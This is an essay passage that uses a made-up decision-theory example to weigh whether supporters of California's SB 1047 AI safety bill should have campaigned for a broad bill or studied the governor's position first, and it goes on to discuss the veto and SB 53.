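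*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) models a legislature that can make as many offers as it likes. Under some conditions, the legislature starts with ambitious bills and retreats so quickly that a patient executive gets nearly everything he wants. Under others, it does better by starting with a weak bill. An executive who wants little change signs it, while one who wants more change rejects it. The legislature learns from the rejection that it can propose a stronger bill. The theory supports starting with either kind of bill, depending on what each side expects of the other. In the model, bargaining ends when the executive signs a bill, whereas California can pass a narrow law and strengthen it later.

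### An invented example

We can calculate the value of such information, at least with made-up numbers. Suppose an advocacy group will have one chance next year to pass a law, and it values a broad law at 10 and a narrow one at 4. The probability that the governor will sign a narrow bill is 0.8. For a broad bill, it is 0.7 if he is receptive and 0.1 if he is not, and the group thinks he is equally likely to be either.

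If the group acts without learning anything more, its options are worth:

Narrow bill: 0.8 × 4 = 3.2

Broad bill: (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) × 10 = 4.0

It should choose the broad bill, and its expected result is 4.0.

Now suppose the group can first run a campaign for a similar broad bill this year. For now, the campaign counts only as a source of information, not for anything it might win. A receptive governor vetoes the bill 30% of the time and an unreceptive one 90% of the time. With even odds of either type of governor, the chance of a veto is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6.

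After a veto, the chance that the governor is receptive falls to 0.15/0.6, or 25%. A broad bill next year is then worth (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1) × 10 = 2.5, so the group should switch to the narrow bill, worth 3.2. After a signature, the chance that he is receptive rises to 0.35/0.4, or 87.5%. The broad bill is then worth (0.875 × 0.7 + 0.125 × 0.1) × 10 = 6.25. Before it knows the outcome, the group can expect:

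0.6 × 3.2 + 0.4 × 6.25 = 4.42

Alternatively, the group could ask people who know the governor. Suppose their answer is right 75% of the time, whichever type he is. Half the time they will call him receptive, and a broad bill is then worth (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1) × 10 = 5.5. The other half of the time, the group should choose the narrow bill. Its expected result is:

0.5 × 5.5 + 0.5 × 3.2 = 4.35

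| What the group does first | Expected result | Gain from information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.00 | – |
| Soundings that are right 75% of the time | 4.35 | 0.35 |
| A campaign for a similar bill | 4.42 | 0.42 |
| Learns the governor's type for certain | 5.10 | 1.10 |

The information from the campaign is worth only 0.07 more than the information from soundings, a difference of less than 1% of the value of the broad law. The group should run the campaign for the information alone only if it costs barely more than the soundings. Soundings would be just as useful if they were correct about 77% of the time. Below about 63%, they would be worthless, because the group would choose the broad bill whatever it heard. Wiener's experience suggests that casual soundings can easily be that inaccurate.

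### What the example leaves out

The largest omission is that a campaign can win. Suppose the group tries the broad bill first and returns with the narrow one after a veto, with no loss from the delay. Its expected result is:

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3.2 = 5.92

That is higher than every figure in the table. In this version, the group should start with the broad bill even if it is sure the governor is unreceptive, because 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 3.2 = 3.88, which is more than the 3.2 from starting with the narrow bill. When failure does no harm, soundings would not change which bill the group starts with.

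A failed bill usually does some harm. A veto can make the next bill look like a lost cause, and it gives opponents a year to organise. If the veto cut the narrow bill's chance of signature from 80% to below about 61%, a group facing an unreceptive governor would do better to start with the narrow bill. Trying the broader bill first would also delay whatever protection the narrow law offers by a year, which matters in a field where models change within months.

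A campaign also affects the next attempt in other ways. Allies may join, and a governor may publicly commit to acting later. If these effects raise the narrow bill's chance by ten percentage points after a veto, they add 0.6 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.24 to the campaign's value. If newly alerted opponents lower it by ten points, they subtract the same amount. Either change is more than three times the campaign's 0.07 advantage as a source of information. The decision to run a campaign therefore depends much more on the chance of winning, and on who joins each side, than on what the organisers hope to learn.

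### The case for acting

In early 2024, supporters of SB 1047 had a realistic chance of making it law. Newsom signed most bills, and in September bettors still gave this one nearly an even chance. Waiting for better information would have meant giving up that chance for a year while companies trained more powerful models.

Wiener had already tried the simpler alternative of asking for comments, but likely opponents mostly ignored his requests. People take a bill seriously when it might bind them, and much of what he learned later, including Anthropic's terms, came from people who had started to think the bill might pass.

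The campaign also produced things that no survey could, including the AI company employees' public statement and Newsom's written support for compulsory safety protocols. Lawfare wrote that the success of SB 53 "was shaped by an earlier failure", and the Carnegie Endowment called SB 53 the culmination of a yearlong rethink after the veto. A narrow bill in 2024 might have passed without any of this, or it might have died unnoticed in committee, as hundreds of bills do, and few people would have learned anything from it.

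### The case for studying first

Several of the bill's worst problems were drafting mistakes. The perjury clause, the ambiguous shutdown rule and the exemption that developers could not use gave opponents memorable arguments, some of which persisted after the mistakes were fixed. A hostile legal review before February would have taken little effort compared with a seven-month campaign. The flaws were visible in the text, so supporters cannot fairly say they needed the campaign to find them.

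Campaigning for a large package was also a poor way to find out which provisions Newsom would accept, because he made one decision on liability, audits, shutdown, cloud computing and a new board together. Ball's proposal to split the bill would have produced several decisions to compare. Wiener came close to this in 2025, when he started SB 53 with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047 and added more after the experts had reported.

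The fight also did lasting harm. Frazier said that SB 1047 had become a litmus test for membership in the AI safety community, which made it harder for people to support one part of the bill and oppose another. Wiener called the experience exceptionally painful and said that some of his supporters had left him over it. Within a year, investors and companies had started political funds to oppose state AI laws. SB 1047 was probably one of several reasons they did so, since states were considering hundreds of other AI bills.

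Advocates can always find another question to study, so a group that waits until it knows the governor's position may still be waiting when he leaves office. Prior study is most useful when it has a deadline and its result could change the bill. Wiener could have completed a poll, a legal review and a set of paid interviews in the five months between his outline and SB 1047 without delaying the bill.

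### How much one case can support

One veto is little evidence of how often Newsom would veto bills like SB 1047. If an observer initially treated every veto rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then after seeing one such bill vetoed, they should think there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between 22% and 97%. Newsom could sign most such bills or almost none, and his veto rate would still fall within that range.

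More cases would reduce the uncertainty only if they were comparable. SB 53 was a different bill in different circumstances, and Newsom's choices influenced Kathy Hochul's decision on the RAISE Act in New York. The number of comparable decisions on frontier AI is therefore closer to one than to three, so any account of what governors will accept rests mainly on Newsom's decisions in California.

The same caution applies to crediting the SB 1047 campaign for SB 53, the law that followed. California might have passed a transparency law anyway, because the main developers were already publishing safety frameworks and Congress had passed nothing. The best evidence that the campaign contributed is that Newsom commissioned the experts' report on the day he vetoed SB 1047, and Wiener rebuilt his bill around that report. We can only guess how much later the law would have come without the campaign,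 or how much stronger it might have been if Wiener had started with a narrower bill.
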